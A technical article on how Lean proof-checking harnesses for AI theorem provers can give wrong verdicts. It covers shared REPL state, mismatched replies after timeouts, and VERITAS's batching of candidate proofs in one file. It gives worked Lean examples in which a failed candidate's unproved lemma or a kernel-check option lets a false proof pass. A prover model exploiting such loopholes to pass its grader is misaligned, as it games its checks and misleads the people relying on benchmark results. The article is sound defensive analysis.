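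Putting the finished proofs into one file exposes the circle, because Lean reads the file from top to bottom and whichever theorem comes first cannot cite the other. *Aristotle* describes a final step of this kind, in which the system writes each proof its search finds into a self-contained file and runs Lean on that file as a command. It checks for kernel errors, lists the axioms, and determines which lemmas from the original file the proof needed.

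Jason Rute's requirements for a proof checker avoid the problem by keeping the theorem statement separate from the attempted proof. One party writes a reference theorem, with either `sorry` or a real proof, and the untrusted prover supplies a candidate. The checker receives them as two separate exports, looks up the same name in both, and confirms that the types match. The harness can therefore keep a placeholder copy of the target for comparison, and the candidate's proof cannot cite it. Rute also wanted the checker not to rely on `#print axioms`, which is user-interface code and may have bugs.

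## Reused REPL processes and cached imports

A theorem can cite its own placeholder only because the harness has put that placeholder into the environment. Other proofs can also add to that environment. Most harnesses send many proofs to one Lean process, so a verdict can depend on which environment number the harness sends and on what else the process has kept from earlier requests.

### Why harnesses keep Lean running

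Most Lean proofs of competition problems begin with `import Mathlib`, and loading Mathlib can take longer than checking the proof. Patel (2025), in *Lean Repl Cryogenics*, measured 3.2 seconds for the import. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, describe Axiom Math's Lean service and a test of it on 5,000 proofs, where the median proof needed less than a second of elaboration. (This is Jimmy Xin, not the Huajian Xin who worked on DeepSeek's verifier.)

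A harness can avoid most of this overhead by importing Mathlib once and reusing the result. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), the DSP+ paper, reports that this saves about 10 seconds per check on average. In the thread Shan (2025), *How to quickly run a lean file?*, Auguste Poiroux estimated that reuse makes checks about ten times faster on miniF2F and ProofNet. The gain is smaller when the proofs themselves are slow to check. *Kimina Lean Server* (2025), a technical report by Project Numina and the Kimi Team, reports that checking 100 proofs on a laptop took 5 minutes 50 seconds with cached imports and 8 minutes 14 seconds without.

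Import time adds up in training. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with 64 Lean workers that already reused environments. Scoring a batch of 1,024 attempts still took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step. Another 10 seconds of imports per attempt would have added about 160 seconds per batch.

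Milikic and colleagues also compared their batch pipeline with Kimina Lean Server on 10,000 proofs. The mean elapsed time per proof was 0.179 seconds for the batch pipeline and 0.164 seconds for Kimina. Both systems ran 64 workers in parallel, so these figures are presumably the total time divided by the number of proofs. The comparison doesn't measure how much time it takes to keep proofs apart, because both systems reuse environments. The batch pipeline also does more work, since it elaborates the original theorem and checks that the proof preserves its statement.

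### One header and two proofs

Suppose a harness sends the header `import Mathlib` and gets back environment 0. It then submits proof A:

```json
{"cmd": "@[simp] theorem key (n : Nat) : n < 10 := by sorry", "env": 0}
```

The lemma `key` is the false statement that every natural number is less than 10, and its proof is missing. The `@[simp]` tag adds the lemma to the rules that the `simp` tactic uses to simplify goals. Lean gives the `sorry` warning, the harness rejects A, and the reply contains environment number 1.

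Proof B makes the same false claim under another name. The harness can send it to either environment:

```json
{"cmd": "theorem target (n : Nat) : n < 10 := by simp", "env": 0}

{"cmd": "theorem target (n : Nat) : n < 10 := by simp", "env": 1}
```

In environment 0, `simp` has no rule that helps, so Lean reports an error. In environment 1, `simp` uses `key` to close the goal. Lean then reports no errors or warnings, and the `sorries` list is empty because B contains no placeholder. A harness with a message rule like DeepSeek's would accept B.

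Running A does not change environment 0. Patel explains that the REPL uses persistent data structures, so a command produces a new state and leaves the old one intact. A harness can therefore return to environment 0 for every proof, which Reservoir's manual calls backtracking.

In an interactive session, it is natural to send each command to the newest environment, so it is easy to do the same by mistake with unrelated proofs. Each proof then has access to everything before it. In a chain of n proofs, an earlier proof could affect a later one in n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 proofs that is 499,500 pairs, compared with none if every proof starts from environment 0.

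The replies don't show the mistake either. B's reply contains environment number 2 whichever environment B started from, so a harness has to log the number it sent as well as the one it received. The harness could also submit A and B in order at startup and stop if B passes.

### What proof A can do to proof B

The simplest leak is a name collision. If A and B both declare a theorem called `target`, Lean rejects the second. Attempts at one benchmark problem usually share a name, since the harness supplies the statement. The harness would wrongly reject a valid second attempt even if the first had failed, because Lean often adds even failed theorems to the environment. A developer would probably notice this quickly, since almost every problem would allow only one attempt. Giving each attempt a new name would remove the errors but leave the environment shared.

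The trace above shows the more dangerous case, in which B relies on a lemma that A left unfinished. B's proof doesn't have to name the lemma, because `simp` or `exact?` can find it. An axiom check on `target` detects this dependency.

If A had proved a true lemma instead, B could cite it and pass the axiom check too, but B would not compile as a standalone file.

A can also change how Lean reads B. If A globally changed `+` to mean multiplication, as in Rute's example, neither the kernel nor an axiom check would detect the change in environment 1. The harness would have to compare B's elaborated statement with the reference statement elaborated in environment 0. If it elaborated the reference statement in environment 1 too, both statements would use multiplication and the comparison would succeed.

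New notation, instances and `simp` rules can also break valid proofs. For example, an extra `simp` rule may rewrite a goal into a form that the proof's next tactic can't handle.

| What B takes from A | Possible wrong verdict | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A name that is already in use | False reject | Lean's error about the name |
| An unfinished lemma | False accept | Axiom check |
| A finished lemma | Credit for a proof that doesn't compile alone | Rerun in environment 0 |
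| A new meaning for `+` | False accept | Comparison with the statement in environment 0 |
| A new `simp` rule | False reject, or a false accept if the rule is unproved | Rerun in environment 0 |

All of these outcomes follow from how Lean treats successive commands in a file. No published evaluation is known to have chained unrelated proofs this way, and no public report traces a wrong benchmark result to one of these leaks.

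### What a cached header passes on

Starting every proof from environment 0 isolates the proofs from each other, but they all inherit the header's imports, open namespaces and options, which the REPL stores together. The header in Patel's test opens the namespaces `Nat` and `Real`, which lets later code refer to their contents by short names. For example, `sqrt` can refer to the whole-number square root, which rounds down, when `Nat` is open, and to the ordinary square root when `Real` is open. A statement written for one header can therefore fail or change meaning under another.

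The risk arises when a harness replaces a submission's header with a cached one. DSP+ limits this risk by caching only `import Mathlib` and letting each check open its own namespaces. Kimina Lean Server splits each script into a header and a body and looks for a worker that has already loaded the same header.

A harness can lose options in the same way. If it discards a submission's header along with the line that turns off Lean's heartbeat limit, a valid proof could fail, as one did for Xu.

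### State that belongs to the process

An environment number identifies one of the REPL's stored states, but Lean also keeps some information for the whole process. One example is the table of parser aliases, names that syntax definitions can use for pieces of parsing code. Carneiro (2023), in *Non-builtin parser aliases*, asked how a library could add an alias. The resulting method was to use an initializer, code that runs when Lean imports the library.

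In November 2024 Mac Malone explained in that thread that an alias added this way stays available to everything the process elaborates later, even if the next set of imports doesn't include the module that added it. He wrote that Lean's elaborator is currently meant for one environment, or one set of imports, per process, and that "doing otherwise will pose risks".

According to Lean's documentation, a program that runs initializers also must not run them with several threads, load two versions of the same module, or free the memory that holds imported modules.

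A request without an `env` field gets a new environment, but not necessarily a clean process. This matters little to a harness that uses one header for every proof, because all its proofs need the same imports. A service that accepts many different headers has more reason to give each header its own process. In Carneiro's thread, users reported no wrong verdicts, only a crash that occurred when a program loaded a module whose alias had not been set up.

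Saving environments to disk causes related problems. The REPL can "pickle" an environment, which means writing it to a file that another process can load. According to Reservoir's manual, the file records only the changes relative to the imports, so the loading process needs the same libraries. In Patel's test, the file was only 1.5 KB, but loading it took 2.4 seconds, not much less than a fresh import.

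In April 2025 Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, reviewed a change to the REPL in Morrison's thread. He called it problematic that a single process can unpickle more than once, but thought this was probably no worse than in earlier versions of Lean, and otherwise approved the change. He didn't explain in the comment what could go wrong, and nobody in the thread linked repeated unpickling to a false accept.

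Even a single unpickling can crash Lean. Ahuja (2025), in *cannot evaluate `[init]` declaration ... in the same module*, wanted to check many AI-generated proofs of one lemma without reloading everything above it. Ahuja saved the context, loaded it in a new process and submitted a proof that used `gcongr`, a tactic for inequalities, and Lean crashed. Other examples crashed on `norm_num` and `linarith`, which many competition proofs use for arithmetic. The same commands worked in one session without pickling.

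Ullrich replied that pickling is fundamentally incompatible with some of Lean's metaprogramming features, and recommended continuing from the point just before the theorem in a running process. The same error occurred in LeanInteract 0.9.2 when a server restarted after a timeout and tried to restore its saved session.

According to Reservoir's manual, the REPL also doesn't correctly save and restore scoped notation (notation that is active only while a particular namespace is open), so a proof that needs the notation may fail. These faults are more likely to cause false rejects than false accepts, unless the harness treats a crash as success. A harness that records a crash as "not proved" would reject valid proofs because they use `linarith`.

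Patel tried copying the whole process instead, using CRIU, a Linux tool that can save a running program to disk and restore it later. Restoring a REPL with Mathlib loaded took 0.5 seconds, although the saved image was 455 MB. Because the image contains the process's memory, a harness could in principle start every proof from an identical copy of a clean process. Patel wanted to run proof searches in parallel, and tested speed but not isolation.

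### Memory left over from earlier requests

Proofs checked in one process also draw on the same limited memory, even when each starts from environment 0. *Long-Session Memory*, part of the documentation for lean-rs, a Rust library for running Lean, describes a test with a small set of modules. After 16 fresh imports, memory use had risen from about 50 MiB to about 3.6 GiB, even though the program dropped each environment immediately. Only ending the process freed that memory. Reusing an imported environment for hundreds of elaborations added almost no memory use.

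Lean maps a library's compiled files directly into memory and can safely release them only when nothing refers to their contents. A harness that reloads its imports for each proof in the same process therefore repeats the import work every time and keeps the memory from earlier imports. The documentation recommends reusing environments and restarting the process after a limited number of imports.

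In tactic mode, memory also grows during a search, because the REPL keeps each proof state so that the program can return to it. In *REPL garbage collection or fast pickleload*, Shan (2025) had this problem during a search and found that restarting and unpickling took about 3 seconds. Shan then wrote a change that deletes chosen proof states. In a test, the process reused the freed memory for new states, so its total memory use stopped growing, although it did not return the freed memory to the operating system.

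This growth can cause a harness to reject a valid proof. A proof that needs a lot of memory, such as the one for `mathd_numbertheory_221`, might finish in a new process but run out of memory in one that already holds thousands of proof states, even if the harness chooses the right environment number. If a proof runs out of memory, the harness should retry it in a new process before recording "not proved".

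### Replies that arrive after a timeout

The REPL reads requests from its input and writes replies to its output. The requests and replies in Reservoir's manual contain no identifier linking a reply to its request, so a program has to match them by order. This fails if the program stops waiting for a slow proof but leaves the process running, because the late reply can then be matched to the next request.

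Suppose a harness sends A, a valid proof that takes 70 seconds, and gives up after 60. It then sends B. Ten seconds later the REPL finishes A and writes its reply, and the harness reads that as the reply to B. Every later reply is off by one:

| Proof | Correct verdict | Reply the harness reads | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proved | None within 60 seconds | Not proved |
| B | Not proved | A's | Proved |
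| C | Proved | B's | Not proved |
| D | Not proved | C's | Proved |

All four verdicts are wrong, but the harness still reports two proofs out of four, the correct total. Over a long run, the acceptance rate would hardly change. In training the effect would be much worse, because the model's rewards would have little to do with its proofs.

The simplest protection is to end the process after a timeout and start a new one, which must repeat the import. A service that handles many requests at once needs an identifier for each request. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes the system behind Aristotle, the company's prover. In that system, quick tactics do not wait for slow ones, so replies can arrive out of order. The client matches each reply to its request by the identifier they share.

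Environment numbers can also get mixed up, because a number has meaning only in the process that issued it. Environment 1 in one worker may contain a different proof from environment 1 in another worker, or in the same worker after a restart. Harmonic had a similar problem in an early version of its service, because two machines could have state files with the same name. Its engineers added the machine's name to each reference so that a request could not load the wrong state.

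Harmonic describes both measures as part of the design, not as responses to wrong verdicts. No known public report describes a mismatched reply changing a benchmark score.

### How five designs separate proofs

Kimina Lean Server keeps a pool of REPL processes. When a script arrives, the server finds an idle worker with the same header, or creates one if none exists, and sends it only the body. It uses a least-recently-used cache, which discards the entries that have gone unused longest to make room. Proofs stay separate as long as the server sends each body to the environment that the header produced, but they still share a process with whatever ran in that worker before.

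LeanInteract leaves more to the programmer, who still chooses the environment for each command and can therefore make the chaining mistake described above. According to LeanInteract's *Lean Servers*, `LeanServer` is a simple wrapper around the REPL, and `AutoLeanServer` adds memory management and session caching.

LeanInteract's session cache lets work continue after a restart, timeout or crash, and several servers can share one cache. The default is `PickleSessionCache` in an older version of the documentation and `ReplaySessionCache` in the current version, *Session Cache API*. Its name suggests that `ReplaySessionCache` restores a session by rerunning the earlier commands. That should avoid the faults of pickling, but it takes time and depends on replaying the right commands.

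Poiroux (*REPL*, June 2025) proposed a way to reuse work without choosing environment numbers. The program submits whole files, and the REPL compares each one with every file and command it has already processed, finds the longest matching beginning, and continues from there. The idea came from an earlier experiment by Kim Morrison. In Poiroux's example, the first file took about 8 seconds on a laptop. A second file that shared only its import with the first took about 0.02 seconds, and a third that also shared some theorems took about 0.01 seconds.

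The REPL finds the match by storing earlier text in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a branch. The search takes time proportional to the length of the new text, regardless of how many earlier texts are stored. The reuse extends to the opening tactics of a proof, so a program could build a proof step by step in command mode. Poiroux described this as an alternative to tactic mode "without the buggy parts".

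This design makes the leaks in the trace much harder to cause. B can use `key` only if B's own file starts with the same declaration of `key`, and then the lemma would also be available in a fresh run. However, the design doesn't isolate process-wide state, and someone has to restart the REPL if an imported module changes on disk.

AXLE gives every request its own sandboxed process. According to Xin and colleagues, definitions, options, attributes and memory from one request don't persist into the next, and a crash affects only the request that caused it. The sandbox also blocks network access and writes to the file system. AXLE therefore doesn't support proof search one tactic at a time, which needs a proof state that lasts between requests.

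Aristotle supports such a search and sends the proof state with each request. Harmonic found that these states compress to about 8% of their original size, which made it practical to return them to the client. Any worker can then continue any search, and a search survives the loss of a machine. Harmonic calls the service "semantically stateless". The term describes what a request depends on, so the process that handles it could still be long-running. Workers can load many states one after another, which resembles the repeated unpickling that Ullrich warned about, although Harmonic doesn't report any problem with it.

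| Design | What it reuses | What separates the proofs | What could still carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | A process with a loaded header | A return to the header's environment | Process-wide state and memory |
| LeanInteract | Environments that the program chooses | The program's choice of environment | Anything in that environment, process-wide state and memory |
| Poiroux's incremental reuse | Work on identical opening text | A match with the submitted text | Process-wide state, memory and outdated imports |
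| AXLE | Preloaded Mathlib | A separate process for each request | Nothing from earlier requests, by design |
| Aristotle's search | Worker processes | A complete proof state in each request | Process-wide state and memory |

### What isolation costs, and what tests have found

The 5,000-proof test by Xin and colleagues compared AXLE, Kimina Lean Server and a new Lean process for every proof. All three ran on the same type of machine with eight requests at a time:

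| System | Median time per proof | Proofs per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 2.09 | 2,389 s |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 2.13 | 2,351 s |
| New Lean process | 5.14 s | 1.03 | 4,873 s |

Starting Lean from scratch roughly doubled the total time, but isolating each request with Mathlib already loaded added only 38 seconds to a run of about 40 minutes. Speed is therefore a weak reason to let whole-proof submissions share a process.

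The three systems returned the same verdict on every proof, with 4,708 passes, 287 failures and 5 timeouts. This is the best public evidence that ordinary proofs don't affect one another in Kimina's pool, but it can't rule out a rare leak. If sharing a process changed one verdict in ten thousand, independently of the others, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no disagreement in 5,000 proofs. The proofs also came from a dataset in which about 94% compile, so few would have left broken lemmas behind, and nobody had trained a model to look for a leak.

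Milikic and colleagues reran Lean on 2,004 programs that their pipeline had already labelled, and four of the stored labels did not match the new results. They don't give a cause. Leaked REPL state is one possibility, but the original labels also depended on whether the proof had the right statement, so a proof of the wrong theorem could be labelled "invalid" and still compile without errors in the new run.

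### Using shared state for search and a fresh run for the verdict

Several recent systems accept the risks of shared state while searching for a proof, then check the result separately. Aristotle does this by running Lean on a self-contained file. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that uses Kimina for intermediate checks, some of which may involve incomplete proofs. The system counts a task as solved only after a fresh verification of the completed work.

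*LeanFlow* (2026) describes a similar division. Its feedback tool, LeanProbe, prepares the environment as it stands just before the target theorem and tries replacement proofs in it. Its results serve only as feedback, and final acceptance requires an ordinary Lean run on the file or project.

The final run also allows stricter checks. In Shan's thread, Eric Wieser recommended replaying any miniF2F proof from its compiled file and checking its axioms. Mario Carneiro pointed out that the REPL's pickled files use the same extension as Lean's compiled files, but that only the REPL's unpickling command can read the pickled files. A harness therefore has to compile a proof outside the REPL to replay it.

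Rerunning accepted proofs in a new process removes false accepts caused by earlier proofs, if the harness reads the output correctly. It does not recover valid proofs that the search rejected because of a name collision, a crash or a lack of memory, since the harness never sends those proofs to the final check. To recover them, the harness also has to rerun a sample of its rejected proofs in new processes and count how many pass.

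## VERITAS and the checking of many proofs in one file

Starting a new Lean process for every check does not isolate proofs from one another if the harness puts several in the same file. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that puts several proofs in one file to save time. The prover involves no training. It prompts a general-purpose language model for proofs and uses Lean's output to guide further attempts.

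For each theorem, VERITAS first asks the model for five complete proofs and checks them together. If all five fail, it begins a search in which the model writes six candidates at a time, each continuing from steps that Lean has already checked. VERITAS solved 86.9% of miniF2F's 244 test problems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna. The first five proofs alone solved 71.7% and 61.1%, respectively.

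### How one run gives many verdicts

To check K candidates, the harness writes K `private` copies of the theorem, named `_p0`, `_p1` and so on, into one file. Each copy consists of the statement, the steps already checked and one candidate. The harness then runs Lean once and gets a line of JSON for every message. Each message includes a position, which the harness can use to identify the candidate and the line within it.

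The harness accepts a candidate if Lean logs no message for it. If the only message is that goals remain unsolved at the end, it treats the candidate as a correct but unfinished proof and keeps the remaining goal for the search. It rejects everything else and takes the line of the first error as the failing step.

The search depends on these line numbers. VERITAS keeps the steps before the failing line as a new starting point and also tries replacing the failing step with standard tactics from a fixed list. With GPT-6 Luna, 21 of the 53 theorems the search added came from repairing a single step this way.

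Taken literally, the acceptance rule is stricter than DeepSeek's. It rejects a candidate for any message, so the spelling of the `sorry` warning doesn't matter. It would also have rejected DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs, because the tactic's suggestions are messages. But it would reject valid proofs over an unused-variable warning, so the code may well ignore some kinds of message. Like DeepSeek's rule, it accepts a proof when there is no evidence of failure, without requiring evidence of success.

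Acharya and colleagues timed the method on 20 miniF2F theorems. One run with six candidates was 5.9 times as fast as six separate runs, and with 16 candidates the factor was 15.3. A simple model shows where the time goes. If starting Lean and importing Mathlib takes F seconds and each candidate takes c seconds, the speed-up is

K(F + c) / (F + Kc).

Both measurements fit an F about 300 times as large as c. The candidates in the test must have been very quick to check, or Lean checked several in parallel. The speed-up would be smaller for slower proofs. If each candidate took a fifth as long as the import, it would be about 3.3 for six candidates and 4.6 for 16.

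Lean has to elaborate the shared statement K times because the file repeats it in every copy, although the paper also lists this elaboration as work that Lean does only once. The saving comes from running the import once, which a REPL with a loaded header also does without putting the candidates in one file.

### What `private` does not hide

`_p1` can use `_p0`, although Acharya and colleagues write that candidates do not interfere "because each is its own private theorem". According to The Lean Language Reference, a private declaration is not accessible outside the module that defines it (*Modifiers*), but private information is generally visible within its module (*Source Files and Modules*). Here the module is the whole file. The different names stop Lean from rejecting `_p1` as a duplicate, but they do not hide `_p0` from it.

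Here is a batch of two candidates for the false claim that every natural number equals its own square:

```lean
import Mathlib

private theorem _p0 (n : Nat) : n * n = n := by
  omega

private theorem _p1 (n : Nat) : n * n = n := by
  exact _p0 n
```

The first candidate calls the linear arithmetic tactic `omega`, which fails. Lean logs an error on line 4, fills the gap with `sorry` as part of its usual error recovery, and adds `_p0` to the environment. The second candidate, `_p1`, cites `_p0`, which has exactly the right statement, so Lean reports no error. Lean also gives no `sorry` warning for `_p1`, because the placeholder is in `_p0`.

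The harness assigns the error to candidate 0 and rejects it. It finds no message for lines 6 and 7, so it accepts candidate 1. This is the same false accept as `ex_attempt`, except that a failed attempt, rather than the harness, left the unproved copy behind.

This kind of interference and the others described below follow from VERITAS's published design and from how Lean works. None has been reported as a failure of VERITAS, and the released code may contain safeguards that the paper doesn't describe.

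The model would also have to write `_p0`, a name that does not appear in the prompts. A tactic that searches the environment might find the theorem without the model naming it, but that depends on whether the search includes private names and names that begin with an underscore. VERITAS doesn't train on its verdicts, so it would not reinforce a lucky guess. A training harness with the same design would be at greater risk of doing so.

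All the candidates in a batch are for the same theorem, so citing an earlier candidate does harm only if that candidate is not a complete proof.

### When one candidate changes how Lean reads the next

Candidates reach Lean as text, and a mistake in one can change what happens to the text after it.

Suppose candidate 0 ends with an open bracket, as in `exact foo (`. Lean reads on to the next token, candidate 1's `private`, and reports it as unexpected. It then resumes parsing from that token, so it still checks candidate 1 normally. Recent versions of Lean should start the error's range in candidate 0, at the whitespace before `private`. A harness that used the end of the range instead would assign the error to candidate 1.

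That would produce two wrong verdicts. Lean normally suppresses further errors from a command it could not fully parse, so candidate 0 might have no other message, and the harness would then accept it. Lean still elaborates such a command. Murrills (2025), in *Panic while typing eval'd `fun`*, traced a crash to a `sorry` that Lean produced while elaborating a half-typed expression. A malformed candidate could therefore also leave an unproved theorem behind.

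An unclosed comment is worse. A block comment in Lean runs from `/-` to the matching `-/`, and Lean treats it as white space. If candidate 0 opens a comment and doesn't close it, Lean skips all the later candidates. A complete comment in one of them wouldn't help, because comments nest and its `-/` would close only the inner one.

In the thread Massot (2023), *Comment bug*, James Gallicchio mentioned that Lean gives an error when a file ends inside a comment. Lean probably reports the error at the end of the file, where the parser runs out of text. If the first candidate in a batch of six left a comment open, the harness would then assign the error to the last candidate. It would accept the four in between because they had no messages, although Lean had never checked them. If Lean reported the error at the opening `/-` instead, the harness would accept all five later candidates.

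Lean also stops reading a file at `#exit` or a misplaced `import`. A misplaced import may be the most likely accident in practice, since a model may answer with a complete file that begins with `import Mathlib`. Lean then reports the import and leaves the rest of the batch unchecked. VERITAS prompts the model for tactics only, which makes such answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Options can carry over too. Lean community's *Extra* explains that `set_option` stays in force for later commands unless `in` follows it, limiting it to the next command or term. To set an option for the rest of the file, a candidate's text would have to finish its proof and start a new command. If that command turned on `debug.skipKernelTC`, Lean would add later theorems without the kernel check. A proof like the one in Gittis's post, which only the kernel rejected, would then produce no error.

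A candidate could also open a namespace and never close it. Buzzard (2021) found in *no need to close namespace* that Lean 4 compiles such a file. Lean would add the namespace to the name of each later theorem, so a harness that looked for the plain name `_p1` might not find it.

| Candidate 0 contains | Where Lean reports a problem | What happens to later candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A failed proof | At the failing step | They can cite `_p0` |
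| An unclosed bracket | Between candidates 0 and 1 | Lean checks them normally |
| An unclosed comment | Probably at the end of the file | Lean never checks them |
| `import` or `#exit` | At that command | Lean never checks them |
| A `set_option` command without `in` | Nowhere | Lean checks them under the new option |

VERITAS's results suggest that such accidents were rare, if they happened at all. miniF2F contains some false statements, and a harness that accepts unchecked text would accept it for these as readily as for true ones. A model that VERITAS uses to judge which theorems are worth more effort marked nine statements as false in the Haiku run and 12 in the Luna run. VERITAS solved only one of these. Either the model misjudged that statement or the accepted proof is faulty, and compiling the proof by itself would show which.

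This is weaker evidence than planted canaries would give, because VERITAS spends less effort on theorems it classifies as hopeless. But 25 theorems remained unsolved in every run with Haiku, including repeated runs and tests with parts of the system removed, as did 28 in every run with Luna. If false accepts were common, some would probably have occurred on these theorems.

### One slow candidate can sink the batch

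VERITAS allows 90 seconds for each run of Lean, so the candidates in a batch share one time limit. If one candidate takes too long, Lean doesn't finish the file and the harness has no complete output for the others. Six candidates that each need 20 seconds would also exceed the limit if Lean checked them one after another, although each would finish in time if checked alone.

VERITAS splits a batch that times out and tries again, rather than discarding it. Acharya and colleagues list this among four details of proof checking that change results. Discarding the batch would lose valid proofs, possibly including the slow candidate. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked proofs that had exceeded a 60-second limit, allowing more time, 58.1% of those that then got a verdict were valid.

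Splitting a batch takes time. The paper doesn't specify how VERITAS divides a batch, but suppose it splits six candidates into halves and one candidate never finishes. The batch of six times out, then the half with the slow candidate, then one or two smaller groups. Together, these timeouts take between 270 and 360 of the 600 seconds allowed for the theorem. Checking all six candidates separately after the first timeout would take 180 seconds plus five short runs.

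The harness must also ignore any output that Lean printed before the timeout. Otherwise, candidates that Lean had not reached would have no messages, so the acceptance rule would count them as proved. The same applies if Lean crashes or runs out of memory. An error exit code alone doesn't show that the run was cut short, because a completed batch with one failed candidate produces one too.

Time limits had a small effect on VERITAS's scores. Unsolved theorems that had reached the 600-second limit got one more attempt. With Luna, 12 theorems were retried, and the number solved rose from 199 to 202. With Haiku, five were retried, and the number solved did not change.

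### Ways to keep the candidates apart

A harness could easily write each candidate as an `example` instead of a theorem. According to Lean's *Module Contents*, Lean elaborates an example and then discards the result. Later candidates could not cite the discarded candidate, but the harness would have no name on which to run an axiom check. It could also put each candidate in its own section, which would limit the scope of options and most other settings. Neither change helps with an unclosed comment.

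A fresh-name check would give the theorems random names for each batch and reject any candidate whose text contains one of them. This takes a fraction of a second and prevents deliberate citations. It can't prevent a tactic from finding an earlier theorem by searching, and it doesn't address comments or options.

A better addition is a `#print axioms` command after each candidate. The harness would then accept a candidate only if Lean printed a list of permitted axioms for it. Lean would list `sorryAx` for an unproved `_p0` and print no list for a candidate it had skipped, so the harness would reject both. The command works in VERITAS's files but, according to the Lean Language Reference, not yet in files that use Lean's newer module system. The harness would still accept a proof that passed only because an earlier candidate had turned off the kernel check.

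Sending each candidate separately to the environment that the header produced prevents all the kinds of interference in the table. Each candidate also gets its own reply and time limit, so the harness doesn't need to assign messages by position or split batches. Since the import happens only once, this should be about as fast as a batch. However, the harness must keep a Lean process running for a long time, which means dealing with its memory growth and process-wide state and matching replies to requests.

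The other option is to keep the batches and recheck each winning proof alone, in a new file and a new process. This needs one extra run per solved theorem instead of one per candidate. For VERITAS with Haiku, that would add 212 runs to about 1,025. If each took 5.14 seconds, the median that Xin and colleagues measured for a new Lean process, the rechecks would add about 18 minutes. The search phase took about 3.6 hours, summed across theorems.

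| Remedy | What it still misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| `example` and a section for each candidate | Unclosed comments, `import`, `#exit` | Almost none, but no names for an axiom check |
| Fresh name check | Searches by tactics, comments, options | Almost none |
| `#print axioms` after each candidate | A kernel check that an earlier candidate turned off | One command per candidate |
| Separate branches from one header | State that belongs to the process | A long-running process to manage |
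| Recheck of each winner alone | Valid proofs that the batch rejected | One new process per solved theorem |

As in tactic mode, the recheck has to happen while the search can still continue, because VERITAS stops working on a theorem as soon as it accepts a proof. The paper proves that every theorem solved in the first five attempts still counts as solved after the search, but this means that a theorem falsely accepted in those attempts also still counts as solved.

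## Second checks on accepted proofs and what they found

A recheck helps only if it uses information that the first check did not. Auguste Poiroux's first recheck of DeepSeek's solutions relied on the same messages as DeepSeek's harness, so it missed the broken `apply?` proof too. That proof, which Lean 4.9 silently dropped, is a useful test for other checks.

### What each check reads

A build gives a harness an exit code and a message log. lean4checker replays the declarations in the compiled file, but it can't check whether the expected theorems are among them. In Rute's thread, Mario Carneiro pointed out that a well-formed compiled file is not evidence by itself, because it could be empty.

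`#print axioms` and Rob Lewis's autograder look up a theorem by its name. GasStationManager's SafeVerify compares two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submitted proof. Comparator, a newer tool from Lean's developers, also compares a submission with a trusted statement, and builds the submission in a sandbox.

| Check | What it reads | Result for the `apply?` theorem in Lean 4.9 |
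|---|---|---|
| `lake build --wfail` | Exit code | Success |
| Search for errors and `sorry` warnings | Message log | Nothing found |
| lean4checker | Declarations in the compiled file | Success |
| `#print axioms` | The named theorem and what it depends on | Unknown constant |
| Autograder | The assigned theorem in the submission | Declaration not found |
| SafeVerify | Trusted statement and submission, both compiled | Declaration not found |
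| Comparator | Trusted statement and exported proof | No published run; should reject |

The first three results come from Zhu's small version of the proof, and the SafeVerify result comes from DeepSeek's own miniF2F file. Lewis had to adapt the autograder to Lean 4.9, but changed only the file paths, not the checking code.

From Lean 4.13 on, the theorem enters the environment with a `sorryAx` placeholder inside. lean4checker should still accept it, because `sorryAx` is one of Lean's own axioms and the tool doesn't restrict which axioms a proof may use. Jason Rute therefore proposed counting a proof as passing `#print axioms` only if the command prints a result, which shows that the theorem exists, and the result lists no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

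*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends Comparator but lists the `apply?` bug among the problems it does not address. This seems to conflict with the Lean Language Reference, which describes Comparator as checking that the proved statement matches the trusted one. A submission without the theorem should fail that check. The two sources are consistent if the paper means only that Comparator doesn't fix the bug in Lean itself.

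### When the axiom list was wrong

`#print axioms` would have exposed the `apply?` proofs, but it had a fault of its own in Lean 4.19. Thomas Zhu came across it while investigating DeepSeek's miniF2F solution, and Deming Xu tested this example in several versions:

```lean
universe u

theorem f : False := by
  let a {α : Type u} : α → α := id
  sorry

#print axioms f

theorem g : 1 + 1 = 3 := False.elim f
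```

The proof of `f` is `sorry`, and the line above it introduces a universe level that the statement `False` doesn't contain. In Lean 4.18.0, `#print axioms f` listed `sorryAx`. In a release candidate of 4.19.0, the same command reported that `f` did not depend on any axioms.

Zhu explained this in Jiang's thread. Lean had begun to elaborate declarations in parallel, and it kept one view of the environment for general use and another for what the kernel had accepted. After the universe error, `f` was in the general view but not in the kernel's. `#print axioms` found the name in the general view, so it did not report an unknown constant. It then looked for axioms in the kernel's view, which did not contain `f`, and returned an empty list.

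An empty axiom list passes any test for forbidden axioms. It is also normal for a simple proof, so a harness can't treat it as suspicious. A harness that checked only the axiom list would have accepted `f`.

This time Lean's messages were correct. It gave the `sorry` warning and an error about the universe level, so a rule like DeepSeek's would have rejected the proof. The kernel was also unaffected. Lean reported an unknown constant when `g` referenced `f`. Zhu suggested running both a build and an axiom check as an ad hoc remedy, since each catches the case that the other misses. Rute worried that some future fault might go undetected by both.

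A change to Lean soon fixed the command. The bug shows why a checker should replay a proof before it collects axioms. SafeVerify uses the same axiom-collecting function as `#print axioms`, but runs it on the environment built by the replay. Every declaration in that environment has been through the kernel, so the two views cannot differ. Zhu was at first concerned about SafeVerify's use of the function, but withdrew the objection after learning this. Carneiro also considered the function correct for any environment the kernel would construct.

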